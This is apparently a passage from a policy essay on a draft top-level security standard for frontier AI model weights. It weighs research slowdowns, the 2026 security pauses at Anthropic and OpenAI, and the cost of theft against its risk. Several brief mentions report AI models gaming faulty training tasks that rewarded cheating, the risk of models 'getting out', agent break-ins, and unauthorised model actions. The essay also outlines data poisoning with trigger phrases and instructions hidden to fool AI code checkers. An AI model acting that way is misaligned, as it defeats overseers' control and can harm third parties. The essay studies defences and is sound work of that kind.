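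Current products only partly meet this requirement. Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer confidential computing, but they depend on a protected area of the server's processor to isolate their memory and verify code. The threat models for commercial chips also exclude physical attacks. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does not require trusting the processor, which suggests that the requirement is achievable.

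Chip-makers must design such features in before production starts, so a laboratory cannot add them to chips it already owns. It might have to choose a slower, more secure chip over the fastest new one. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among all AI security priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Some of the paper's writers work for Irregular, a security company that discloses it could profit from the recommendations.

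To secure its supply chain, a company has to keep an inventory of its direct suppliers, screen their key developers, and use X-rays and electrical tests to check critical parts for signs of tampering. It should also buy from several sources where it can, which is difficult for AI chips because few companies make them.

Nobody can currently comply fully with the draft because of the gaps in chips, vetting and network security. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the Task Force, states that current best practice at frontier companies does not reach SL5.

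### Everything that comes in

A model needs a constant supply of outside data, and the draft treats all of it as a possible means of attack. An attacker could plant text in the training data that makes the finished model misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input, or hide instructions in a program to fool the AI system checking it. The draft requires new data to stay in a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, until automated screening has cleared it. People review what the filters flag. The rule applies to training sets, prompts, code, images, sound and video.

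Screening slows the small imports that research depends on, such as a public software library or a rival's newly published test. Training data is hard to screen because there is so much of it. If a filter wrongly flagged one document in 10,000, a collection of a billion documents would leave 100,000 harmless ones for people to read. The draft lets the company review a sample instead, and set stricter thresholds for riskier material. When detection improves, the company may have to scan old data again.

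The protection that screening provides is uncertain. The Task Force calls reliable detection an open research problem and describes the best available measures as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Screening also adds little protection against theft of the weights, because the outbound cap applies whatever gets in. It is worthwhile mainly for a company that fears sabotage. For a company concerned only with theft, it is probably the least worthwhile requirement in the draft, although it should still catch some of the cruder malicious code.

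### Selling access to the same model

In 2025, Thiergart still listed it as an open question whether anyone could run models at all under SL5. The draft lets a company run a covered model, but defines deployment as use by the company's own staff and systems. The company cannot sell customers access to the model from the SL5 Network, because the network has no public part and no outside connection. RAND's 2024 description of SL5 allowed an outside connection where the model was in production use.

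If a company instead served customers from a second copy in an ordinary data centre, a thief would target that less protected copy, and the money spent on the enclaves would be wasted. Even over a perfectly secure connection, customers would receive the model's answers, which the draft's requirements are also meant to protect.

A more realistic option is to keep the strongest models for the company's own use and sell weaker ones that it does not count as covered. The company then loses the difference between what customers would pay for the best model and for the next best. Since the company decides which models are covered, it could also release a covered model later, when others have caught up and theft would matter less. It would then lose the income from the months when the model would have sold at the highest price.

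RAND's design for secure data centres, intended for finished models, would let some outside users in. It divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let information through in one direction only. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as intended. RAND recommends these centres only for narrow uses, which suggests that SL5 can accommodate a few carefully chosen users but hardly millions of subscribers.

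The Task Force accepts the loss of customers because it has in mind a company that is close to fully automating its AI research. It expects such a company to gain more from using the model to improve AI and speed up science than from selling access to it. The draft cites forecasts by OpenAI and Amodei that such automation is only a few years away. The project's description at MATS also limits the project's aim to "core internal operations".

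The Task Force's expectation is plausible, and companies already hold back their best models for short periods, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon. But research brings in no money for chips until it leads to something a company can sell. A company that held back its best model for a year would need investors willing to wait, or weaker models that still sold well. It would also compete with any rival that kept selling its best model and spent the income on more computing power. Google's condition that the whole field adopt exceptional security therefore matters most for deployment.

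Like customers, independent testers would lose access. They often examine a model over an ordinary connection before release, but to examine a covered model they would have to come to a Red Zone, under escort and without their usual online tools.

### One experiment in two laboratories

Suppose a researcher has an idea for detecting when a model is about to give an answer that it internally represents as false. She wants to record the numbers the model computes while it answers several thousand questions, and look for a pattern that appears with the false answers. She needs the weights of the company's strongest model and code that another group has published.

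In an ordinary laboratory, she doesn't need approval for any step of the experiment. Her account already lets her use the model on the research cluster, so she downloads the published code, adapts it, starts a live session and runs the first questions. She doesn't find the pattern, so she tries a different layer of the model, and then another.

Under the draft, she would already have been vetted. The table leaves this out because vetting happens once for the job, not for each experiment. The count assumes that she has SenL-5 clearance, that the filters flag nothing, and that the company requires two people to approve each run on the weights.

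| Stage | In the ordinary laboratory | Added under the draft standard | Added steps | Added approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a screen | Log in | Pass the interlocking doors; have a second authorised person present | 2 | 0 |
| Getting the published code | Download it | Hold it in the staging area; screen it | 2 | 0 |
| Preparing her program | Save the file | Human review; security testing; signature | 3 | 1 |
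| Running it on the weights | Start it | Authorisation by two people, including a custodian | 1 | 2 |
| Reading the results | Look at whatever seems interesting | Reduce the results inside the enclave to what may leave it | 1 | 0 |
| **First run** | | | **9** | **3** |

If the filters flag the published code, a human reviewer has to clear it, which adds a fourth approval. If she has only SenL-4 clearance, she needs an escort for the whole visit.

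Most of the added work comes after the first run. Each time the researcher has to change the program to try a different layer, she repeats the last three stages, which take five steps and three approvals. After ten such changes, the experiment has taken 59 extra steps and 33 extra approvals, including those for the first run. She also has to decide beforehand which summary of the results to take out, because the full recordings may be too large for the cap on outbound data. In an ordinary laboratory, she could look through the full recordings and might notice something she wasn't looking for.

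A sensible company could sharply reduce the number of approvals in any of three ways. The researcher could develop the method on a smaller model outside the enclave and remove most of the errors there without any approvals. The company could sign a general recording tool once and let her choose the layer as a setting, or it could have the two people authorise a series of runs at once. But the more freedom the settings give her, the more the tool resembles the interactive coding that the draft bans, and reviewers would have to make sure that no combination of settings could copy the weights.

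If the behaviour she is studying appears only in the strongest model, the smaller one is no help, and she has to explore inside the enclave. This is true of much of what safety researchers want to know about a new model.

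## How much high security slows development

The researcher who tries ten changes to her program under the draft standard needs 33 extra approvals. If these come one after another and each takes ten minutes, she loses less than a working day. If each takes a day, she loses more than six weeks. How much high security slows development depends on many unknowns like this approval time, and only the laboratories can measure them.

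### Anthropic's prototype

Anthropic has come closest to doing so. In February 2026, it considered building a "mock secure research environment", according to *Previous goals*, an archive of its safety targets. The environment would imitate the company's main workflows under extreme security, at a very small scale, to measure the effect on productivity. It would have isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and similarly strict physical controls.

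Anthropic chose this project in April and planned to finish the first phase, an inventory of components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, by 15 May. On 5 May, it moved the deadline to 30 September to free resources for more ordinary security improvements. It also said early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years.

According to a 19 October update in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, most of the effort went into building prototype environments in which the company runs workloads to test how much the environments will reduce productivity. Anthropic also looked at which systems would take longest to change for air-gapped operation, listed the controls it would need and began putting them into production. It gave other work priority over physical security. The update contains no figure for the loss of productivity and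 no estimate of money or time. Anthropic may have such figures internally, since it redacts the public roadmap and gives the full version to its employees and board.

The prototype can measure how much slower a job runs and how often a missing software package stops it. Because it leaves out the SL5 draft's physical controls, such as guarded rooms, it can't measure how many hours people would spend getting through doors and being escorted. It also can't show how many people would refuse the vetting. Anthropic considered two other pilots but chose neither for this programme. One would have tested continuous vetting for people in high-risk roles. In the other, staff would have reached every model through a controlled interface and never handled the raw weights.

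The update contains one indirect hint about how much high security slows development. Anthropic plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future", only months after it doubted that isolated networks were feasible. It would be unlikely to do this if the tests had shown a crippling loss. But running a finished model is the easiest part of the work to isolate, and Anthropic does not say that it will isolate its research too.

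### Why "reasonable costs" may not last

According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company put its ASL-3 safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025, and the company has kept releasing models since. So a frontier developer can evidently add this much protection and stay competitive. However, "reasonable" is Anthropic's own judgement, and the company gives no figure. The judgement also covers all the ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers, so the share of the costs due to protecting the weights is unknown.

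ASL-3 also doesn't cover the attackers who are most expensive to stop. *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, a critical post on the blog AI Lab Watch, lists them: state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights. Stopping them takes the rebuilt hardware and restricted access that begin at about SL4, so the cost probably rises sharply at that level, and experience with lower levels is a poor guide to how much.

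Anthropic warned that costs might not stay reasonable at higher security levels, and cited RAND's 2024 view that SL5 was not yet possible. These claims concern what one company can build alone and don't measure how much development would slow. Anthropic was explaining why it was dropping its promise to adopt the higher safeguards regardless of what competitors did, so it had a reason to stress the difficulty.

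People who want stronger security also expect it to slow development. The AI Lab Watch post calls SL5 "very costly", especially because it would slow development, although its writer thinks anything less is inadequate for powerful AI. This estimate is somewhat more credible because a lower one would have better suited the writer's case. But the writer acknowledges in a footnote that it is based on impressions from conversations with security people. If those people work at the same few companies, their agreement adds little independent evidence.

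### The pauses and staff moves of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed some of their work in 2026 to strengthen security, and both published dates. The main accounts are Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Several of the steps they took had little to do with theft of the weights.

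| Step | When and how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and pauses most new features | Early April to early summer for most teams | Defence against well-resourced attackers; control of its own AI agents |
| Anthropic freezes changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning | About a month from April | Faulty tasks that rewarded cheating |
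| Anthropic pauses higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks in summer; some still paused on 31 August | Stopping models from getting out |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, after the July break-in at Hugging Face | Isolation and monitoring of its own models |
| OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short of new security requirements | Announced 7 August; a significant number of workloads still paused on 18 August | Possible critical ability in cyber attack |
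| OpenAI holds back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Stronger evidence that the model behaves as intended; a safer training environment |

Anthropic's move in April is the most directly related to weights. The company judged that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that its internal use of AI agents had outgrown its monitoring. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Researchers rotated out of training work to help, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal job.

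If all 150 engineers had stayed for three months, the effort would have taken 37.5 engineer-years. The engineers probably spent less time than that, because teams left as they finished, but the figure excludes the researchers' time and the value of the postponed features. Anthropic does not say how much of the work served reliability or privacy. Even so, the episode suggests that one round of hardening, well short of an air gap, can occupy a large group of engineers for a few months and visibly delay products.

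OpenAI's steps affected research more directly. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI later wrote that the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Right after the Hugging Face break-in, it had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then checked each workload before letting it resume. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had restarted the largest run but was still holding back some smaller experiments. It planned to release Astra soon.

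The longest of these delays to a major run therefore lasted less than two months. OpenAI's stated reasons were misuse of the model and unauthorised actions by it, not theft of the weights. Its policy also required a slowdown at the Critical threshold, and the company called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports.

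The delays are still relevant to weight security, because the same isolation also hinders thieves. If a company needs that isolation for containment anyway, it should attribute only the delay from extra controls to protecting the weights. Nobody has published a breakdown of the delay between containment and weight security.

The pauses also mostly reflect time lost through being unprepared. OpenAI stopped work because its environments did not yet meet the new requirements. A company that had built suitable environments beforehand could have moved its workloads gradually. The think tank IFP argues that developing the tools for SL5 without necessarily using them "does not, in and of itself, slow down AI progress". Anthropic's experience in April suggests that preparation can still slow progress by taking engineers and researchers away from other work. But that slowdown is temporary, whereas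 working under SL5 would slow every experiment for as long as the rules applied.

OpenAI estimates that running its new monitoring system takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. If monitored inference took up 30% of a laboratory's computing power, monitoring would add 6 percentage points, a noticeable but far from prohibitive expense. The estimate covers detectors that look for data theft and other misbehaviour by models, but not any time that people spend waiting.

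### Wartime secrecy and classified research

Economists have better data on wartime patent secrecy. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the secrecy orders that the US patent office placed on more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War, roughly one in 25 of those filed. Inventors under these orders could not disclose their inventions without permission and had to wait for their patents. The office cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so secrecy could last five years for an invention from 1940 but only a few months for one from early 1945.

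Gross used this difference in duration to estimate the effect of secrecy. Simply comparing secret patents with open ones would mislead, because the office chose the more important inventions. He therefore compared each secret patent with others of the same technical class and filing year, and asked whether the gap changed as the period of secrecy got shorter. The main results were:

- **Later inventions.** Among firms and inventors without government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later patents than those from 1940. The gap came mainly from patents filed three to four years later, and then it faded.
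- **Government contractors.** Secrecy had no detectable effect on citations of their patents.
- **Direction of research.** Firms with a high share of secret applications were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts.
- **Sales.** About 10% of new chemical terms from patents that the office had not evaluated for secrecy appeared in the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont. Almost none from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946.

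The secrecy also seems to have worked, since new technical words from the secret patents became common in books only after 1945. It may have reduced invention less than it appears, because a firm that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. Gross thinks this is less likely, since large firms would then have reacted more than small ones, and they did not.

Secrecy orders kept inventions from outsiders but left the inventor's own laboratory free to work as before, whereas weight security mainly restricts the laboratory's own staff. The 15% figure therefore doesn't estimate how much an AI laboratory would slow down. Frontier companies also already withhold their weights and many of their methods, so much of the kind of loss to outsiders that Gross measured has already happened in AI, whatever the security level.

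Two of his other results are more useful. The Du Pont catalogues illustrate the sales a company would lose if it could not offer its best model to customers. The contractors had a government customer and could ask permission to share inventions with military suppliers, which may explain why secrecy did not detectably harm their patents. An AI company with a government contract and a workable way to share results among cleared staff might likewise lose less than one without them.

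Classified research is closer to what SL5 would involve, because staff with security clearances work in guarded buildings on isolated networks. Gross's estimates exclude the most famous example, the Manhattan Project, because its patents differed too much from the rest and stayed secret after 1945. The project built an atomic bomb within a few years, so strict secrecy doesn't rule out fast research when a government will spend almost any amount. But nobody ran the same project in the open for comparison, so we can't tell how much secrecy slowed it.

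Evidence on present-day classified work is mostly testimony. Thiergart called the productivity loss from government-style compartmentalisation "prohibitive", but this was an informed judgement rather than a measurement. AI laboratories also differ from most classified programmes. High security may slow them more, because their staff can leave for a competitor with looser rules and their work depends on outside software that changes constantly. It may also slow them less, because their AI models could take over much of the reviewing and rewrite tools for an isolated network.

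### How a laboratory could measure the cost

A laboratory could learn more by carefully timing its own work for a few months than from any of these analogies. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, usefully lists where time would go. Staff would wait for approvals, or for someone to unlock a workspace after a false alarm. They could take less data out of an experiment, discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and see fewer results from other teams. The essay is a personal opinion and gives no figures, but a laboratory can record each item.

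| Workflow | Time to record | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Changing an experiment on the strongest model | From the change to the next result | Code review and approvals |
| Repairing a failed training run | From failure to restart | No live debugging |
| Using outside code or data | From request to first use | Screening |
| Adopting a new training method | From success on small models to use in a large run | Certification of the code |
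| Hiring a researcher | From job offer to first independent experiment | Vetting |

The laboratory should time safety research separately, because an average over all research could hide a severe loss there. The Apollo researcher expects safety research to suffer most, since so much of it needs wide access to the strongest model. The laboratory should also count the experiments that people consider but then drop because the rules make them too tedious, since these never show up as delays.

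Comparing output before and after strict security is introduced would be nearly useless, because AI is changing researchers' productivity so fast. The gain that Anthropic's staff reported, for instance, doubled from six-fold to 12-fold within a few months. If strict security had taken away a third of the later gain, they would still have reported an increase from six-fold to eight-fold, which would have hidden the slowdown.

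A better method is to assign similar projects at random to the secure environment or the ordinary one and run them at the same time. Both groups need equally good AI assistants, unless the security rules prohibit the best one, in which case any slowdown from losing it counts as an effect of security. Relying on volunteers would distort the comparison, because people who choose the secure environment probably mind it less. A company that plans to move every team can randomize the order and compare the teams that have moved with those still waiting.

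A measured delay in staff work does not slow AI progress by the same proportion, so it has to be converted. The AI Lab Watch post estimates that making a company's staff ten times as fast would speed up overall progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labour. If progress grows as a fixed power *a* of staff productivity, then 10^*a* = 3, so *a* is about 0.48. Halving productivity would then multiply the pace of progress by 0.5^0.48, or about 0.72, a slowdown of 28%. This is only an illustration, since the threefold figure is a rough guess and the relation may not hold in reverse. It also assumes that the chips stay as busy as before. If they stand idle while engineers wait for permission to restart a run, the company loses computing power as well as labour, so the trial should record idle chips as well as people's time.

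A short trial can overstate how much high security slows development. In the first weeks, staff don't know the procedures, reviewers are slow, and nobody has yet built the approved tools that would make most individual reviews unnecessary. A one-month trial would mostly measure the temporary delays caused by switching to the new system.

A short trial can also make the slowdown look too small, especially if few people take part. Suppose each request takes one reviewer an hour on average, and requests arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from request to answer is the review time divided by the fraction of the reviewer's time that is free. An answer therefore takes two hours on average if the reviewer is busy half the time, as in a small trial, and ten hours if the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, as a cost-conscious company might arrange. Participants can also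 postpone awkward jobs until the trial is over, or borrow results from colleagues still working in the ordinary environment.

Other losses take longer to appear. Staff who dislike the rules may need a year to find another job, and a serious fault in a large training run may not happen during the trial. The inventions that wartime secrecy prevented would have come three to four years later. AI research moves faster, but a trial should still last through at least one complete large training run and the research that builds on it.

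The laboratory could publish the results without helping an attacker much. It would only need to report each workflow's ratio of time in the secure environment to time in the ordinary one, along with the number of projects and the controls the trial left out.

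## Weighing the cost against the risk of theft

A laboratory that knows how much strong security slows its work must still decide whether to accept the delay. The decision depends on how likely a theft is, how much security reduces that likelihood, and how much damage a theft would do. Nobody has good figures for any of these, but a calculation with invented figures can still show which of them matter most and why a company and the public may reach different answers.

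### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to work under strong security for one year. Every figure in the table is illustrative.

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Lead over the likely thief (*L*) | 6 months |
| Slowdown from strong security (*s*) | 30% for 12 months |
| Chance of theft in the year without strong security | 50% |
| Chance of theft with it | 10%, a reduction (*r*) of 40 points |
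| Share of the lead that a theft destroys (*d*) | 80% |
| Cost of one month's delay (*c*) | $10 billion |
| Damage from a catastrophe (*D*) | $10 trillion |
| Share of that damage the developer bears (*q*) | 1% |

The security measures slow the developer by 3.6 months (0.30 × 12). A theft would shorten its lead by 4.8 months (0.80 × 6), and the measures make theft 40 percentage points less likely, so on average they save 1.92 months of lead (0.40 × 4.8). If only the lead mattered, the developer would be 1.68 months worse off with the measures than without them, and it should accept them only if they slowed it by 16% or less (1.92 ÷ 12).

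A theft might also lead to a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, with some probability *p*. Preventing 40% of the expected loss is worth *p* × $4 trillion. At $10 billion a month, the 1.68 months cost $16.8 billion, so the benefit exceeds the cost if *p* is above about 0.42%, or roughly one theft in 240.

A developer that bears 1% of the damage would lose only $100 billion in the catastrophe. For it, the measures pay only if *p* is above 42%. In general, they pay for whoever is deciding if

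12 × *s* × *c* < *r* × (*d* × *L* × *c* + *p* × *q* × *D*),

where *q* is 1 for the public as a whole.

If *p* is between 0.42% and 42%, the measures are worth adopting for society but a loss for the company, so the two can agree on the danger and still disagree about whether to adopt them. If both put *p* at 5%, for example, the company would have to bear at least 8.4% of the damage for strong security to be in its own interest.

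The share of the potential cost of these risks that developers bear is unknown, and could be well below 1%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts published that February, notes only that developers bear some of it. As Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the public may never hear of a break-in, in which case the company bears none of that cost.

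The company would accept a 16% slowdown just to protect its lead, so the two interests conflict only over measures that would slow it by more than that.

The public may also value a month's delay differently from the company. Competitors gain some of what the company loses, which makes the public loss smaller, but users may get more from a better model than they pay for it, which makes the loss larger. After the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026, some people called for a temporary slowdown of AI development. They would see little harm in a delay, or even welcome it, at least if competitors slowed down too.

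The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Largest slowdown worth accepting for the lead alone | *p* at which security pays for the public | *p* at which it pays for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0.42% | 42% |
| Slowdown is 15% | 16% | Any | Any |
| Slowdown is 50% | 16% | 1.02% | Never |
| Lead is 12 months | 32% | Any | Any |
| Security cuts theft only to 30% | 8% | 1.32% | Never |
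| Theft was only 20% likely to begin with | 4% | 3.12% | Never |
| Theft destroys 25% of the lead | 5% | 0.75% | 75% |
| Catastrophe costs $1 trillion | 16% | 4.2% | Never |

The public's threshold stays below 5% in every row, while the developer's jumps between "any" and "never". The case for strong security therefore depends much less on the inputs from the public's standpoint than from the developer's. For both, a good deal depends on whether the measures stop thefts. A developer might replace the most tedious rules with a weaker substitute and consider itself protected, but it would still suffer much of the slowdown and get perhaps half the reduction in risk.

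### The record of thefts

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. The report treats leaks separately, so this is consistent with RAND's count of one or two leaked frontier models. Intruders had broken into other systems at leading AI companies, such as Microsoft's email systems.

There may have been a case since then. In October 2026, criminals twice broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that a well-known group that steals for money carried out the first attack. In the second, intruders got in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines.

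Accounts differ on what the hackers took from Fireworks AI. The business magazine Inc. Russia writes that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, mentions "partially created" models but links them to the first attack. Greig lists datasets and "other AI-related data".

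None of the three identifies whose weights they were. Fireworks specialises in open models, so the stolen files were probably versions of those models that customers had adapted for their own use. If so, we can infer little from the case about how well Anthropic or Google guards its best model. It does show that a supplier can be the weak point, and that thieves can reach one without being a state.

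The leading AI companies have said little publicly about attempts to steal their weights. In the autumn of 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt to obtain their weights illegally (Alper, Reuters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*).

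How strongly a lack of publicly known thefts suggests that the risk is low depends on how often a theft would become public. A thief copies the file and leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice, and a victim that does notice has reasons to keep quiet. Suppose five companies have gone three years each without a publicly confirmed theft, which makes 15 company-years. If the public hears of one theft in five, the chance of such a record is 21% when the true risk is 50% a year for each company, and 86% when it is 5%. The record is then about four times as likely under the lower risk. If the public hears of only one theft in 20, the chances are 68% and 96%, so the record does little to show which risk is the true one.

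The past may also be a poor guide because models are becoming more valuable to steal. Brundage expected that training runs would soon cost more than Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which reportedly cost about $1 billion. That is also the largest budget RAND assumes for a top-priority operation. Once a model costs several billion dollars to build, a state that spends that whole budget on stealing it still saves money. The 50% in the example is therefore a guess about a future in which thieves are more capable and want the file more, and the record neither supports it nor rules it out.

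### Whether strong security would work

Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, wrote his essay soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025. It responds to people he half-jokingly calls "security doomers", who think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

Brundage agrees that attackers need to succeed only once, and that they have succeeded against targets that governments took very seriously. Examples include Natanz and the US Office of Personnel Management, from which Chinese hackers stole millions of applications for security clearances. (A laboratory that followed the SL5 draft would collect a similar store of forms about its own staff.) Brundage also agrees that a company can't accept a measure that halves its speed or drives its researchers to a competitor. He writes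 that such measures, taken far enough, could destroy the advantage they are supposed to protect.

Brundage proposes protecting less. He thinks keeping most algorithmic insights secret would probably be too costly. Weights are better suited to protection because the file is very large and hardly anyone, even among researchers, needs to read it directly. A company can let people use the model while making the file very hard to move out of the building, and it needs to do this only for some models. Applied to the worked example, his argument mostly challenges the 30% figure, because the slowdown is that large only if a company tries to secure everything.

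He uses two comparisons to support the claim that such protection can work. Governments keep nuclear weapons both safe from theft and ready for use. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites routinely protect private keys that would be worth billions to a thief, while billions of people rely on those keys every day.

The comparisons with warheads and private keys are weaker than they look. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would not reveal the theft as it would for a warhead. A private key performs one fixed operation inside a small device, whereas a model in use occupies many chips, and its developer keeps changing the software around it. Keys are therefore a good comparison for a finished system that answers questions, but not for a laboratory where people are still training and studying the weights. The example is about the second case,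 research under strong security.

Brundage's test of success is that stealing the weights should cost much more than recreating them, even if protection isn't perfect. This test is more useful than his comparisons. Meeting it would be enough against a thief who cares only about money, but a state in a race also cares about time and might gladly pay twice the price of a training run to have the result six months earlier. Against such a state, security has to make theft slow as well as expensive.

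### How soon stolen weights lose their value

A common argument for accepting the risk of theft is that stolen weights go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open ones, on an index that combines 39 benchmarks. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, concedes that its open model Kimi K3 trails the best American models overall but claims that it beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, CBS News reports. Within a year, anyone may therefore be able to download a model as capable as one stolen today.

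This changes the example considerably. Suppose a rival six months behind steals the developer's model and only uses it. On the day of the theft, the developer's lead is zero. It then grows by a month every month, because the developer keeps improving its models while the stolen one stays the same. After six months, the rival's own models are as good as the stolen one, and the lead is back to six months.

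Averaged over the year, the lead is 4.5 months instead of six, so the theft has destroyed 25% of it. If the loss is 25% rather than 80%, protecting the lead justifies a slowdown of at most 5%.

A theft can't erase a bigger lead than the developer has. Amodei himself estimates that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind, which is less than the "potentially years of technological advantage" that Gekker and colleagues write a theft could erase.

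A shortage of chips further reduces the value of a stolen model. Brundage points out that most AI hardware is used for running models, not for training them. A country whose chips are already in use would have to take some from its own models to run the stolen one, and it could serve fewer people with it than the owner can.

The shortage of chips does much less to prevent a catastrophe, because a group that wants help with a weapon may need only a few copies of the model. The shortage therefore lowers *p* far less than it lowers the share of the lead that a theft destroys.

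The reply to these arguments is that a model that automates research is different, because the thief can use it to build the next one. Suppose the model doubles its owner's pace, which is the speed-up in Anthropic's top threshold. In a year the developer makes 24 months of progress at the old rate and its rival makes 12, so the developer's lead grows from six months to 18. If the rival steals the model at the start of the year and doubles its pace too, the lead at the end is zero, 18 months less than it would have been without the theft. If the rival has fewer chips and reaches only one and a half times its old pace, the lead is six months, which is 12 less than without the theft.

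But a slowdown also loses the developer more progress, because it is moving faster. A 30% slowdown now loses progress that would have taken 7.2 months at the old rate. With the same reduction in the chance of theft, security saves 7.2 months of lead over the rival with equal chips and 4.8 months over the one with fewer. The largest slowdown worth accepting to protect the lead is therefore 30% against the first rival and 20% against the second, compared with 5% for an ordinary model that the thief only uses.

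So both sides of this argument are right about different models. This also means a company doesn't need to guard a model forever. It can move a model out of the strictest environment once others have caught up, as long as its replacement goes in. The company would still need that environment, and most of the slowdown would remain.

### Distillation

A rival can also copy much of a model by training on its answers, a technique called distillation, which may make stealing the weights unnecessary. Brundage thought in early 2025 that people overstated this. To his knowledge, nobody had conclusively shown that the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 partly by distilling OpenAI's o1, and R1 was in any case weaker than OpenAI's best models. He expected some attackers would still want the weights.

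American agencies have since made much stronger claims. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. According to the advisory, distillation is "the core" of these companies' strategy and makes development significantly faster and cheaper. Kimi K3, for instance, was trained on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models.

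These are accusations by one side in a rivalry, and not all the details are reliable. For example, DeepSeek is said to have distilled GPT-5, among other models, for R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out months after R1. Still, the agencies have access to evidence that Brundage lacked, and it would be surprising if campaigns on this scale achieved nothing.

If distillation works well, a theft would destroy less of the lead. Suppose distillation would cut the lead from six months to three whether or not the weights were stolen. Protecting the weights would then justify a slowdown of at most 8%, and the public's threshold for *p* would rise from 0.42% to 0.66%.

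Stopping distillation has drawbacks for customers. A provider can limit how much reasoning it shows, vary its answers or quietly move suspected accounts to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An honest customer whose heavy use arouses suspicion would get worse answers without knowing why. Brundage had predicted that such defences would make the product less useful.

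Distillation is a poor substitute for theft in the two cases where strong security matters most. A rival can't query a model that its owner keeps for internal research. And a model on sale refuses many dangerous requests, so a rival can learn little about those subjects from its answers, whereas a thief who has the weights can train the refusals away. Distillation therefore weakens the argument that security protects a lead, but only for models on sale, and it does little to weaken the argument that theft could lead to catastrophe.

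### The chance of catastrophe

No one has measured *p*, the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* doesn't estimate it either, but does explain why it isn't zero. Besides removing the safeguards, thieves would be free of the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer.

One way to estimate *p* is to break it into steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that stolen weights reach someone willing to do enormous harm, a 20% chance that this person or group has the skill and equipment, and a 20% chance that every defence fails. Multiplying these gives 0.4%, almost exactly the public's threshold. Someone who doubled each guess would get 3.2%, nearly eight times the threshold, and nobody could prove either set of guesses wrong. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether strong security is worth it for the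 public. Reaching the company's 42% this way is much harder.

The cost of security should be weighed only against the harm that a theft would add. If an open model with the same abilities will be available in a year, some of the catastrophes that could follow a theft would happen anyway, a little later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar test of "marginal risk" as one approach to judging the release of open models, but cautions that the test is complex in practice and that small increases in risk can add up over many releases. For stolen weights, the added risk lies mainly in the months before others catch up, when defenders haven't had time to prepare. The added risk is larger if the developer would never have released the model.

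### What outsiders would no longer see

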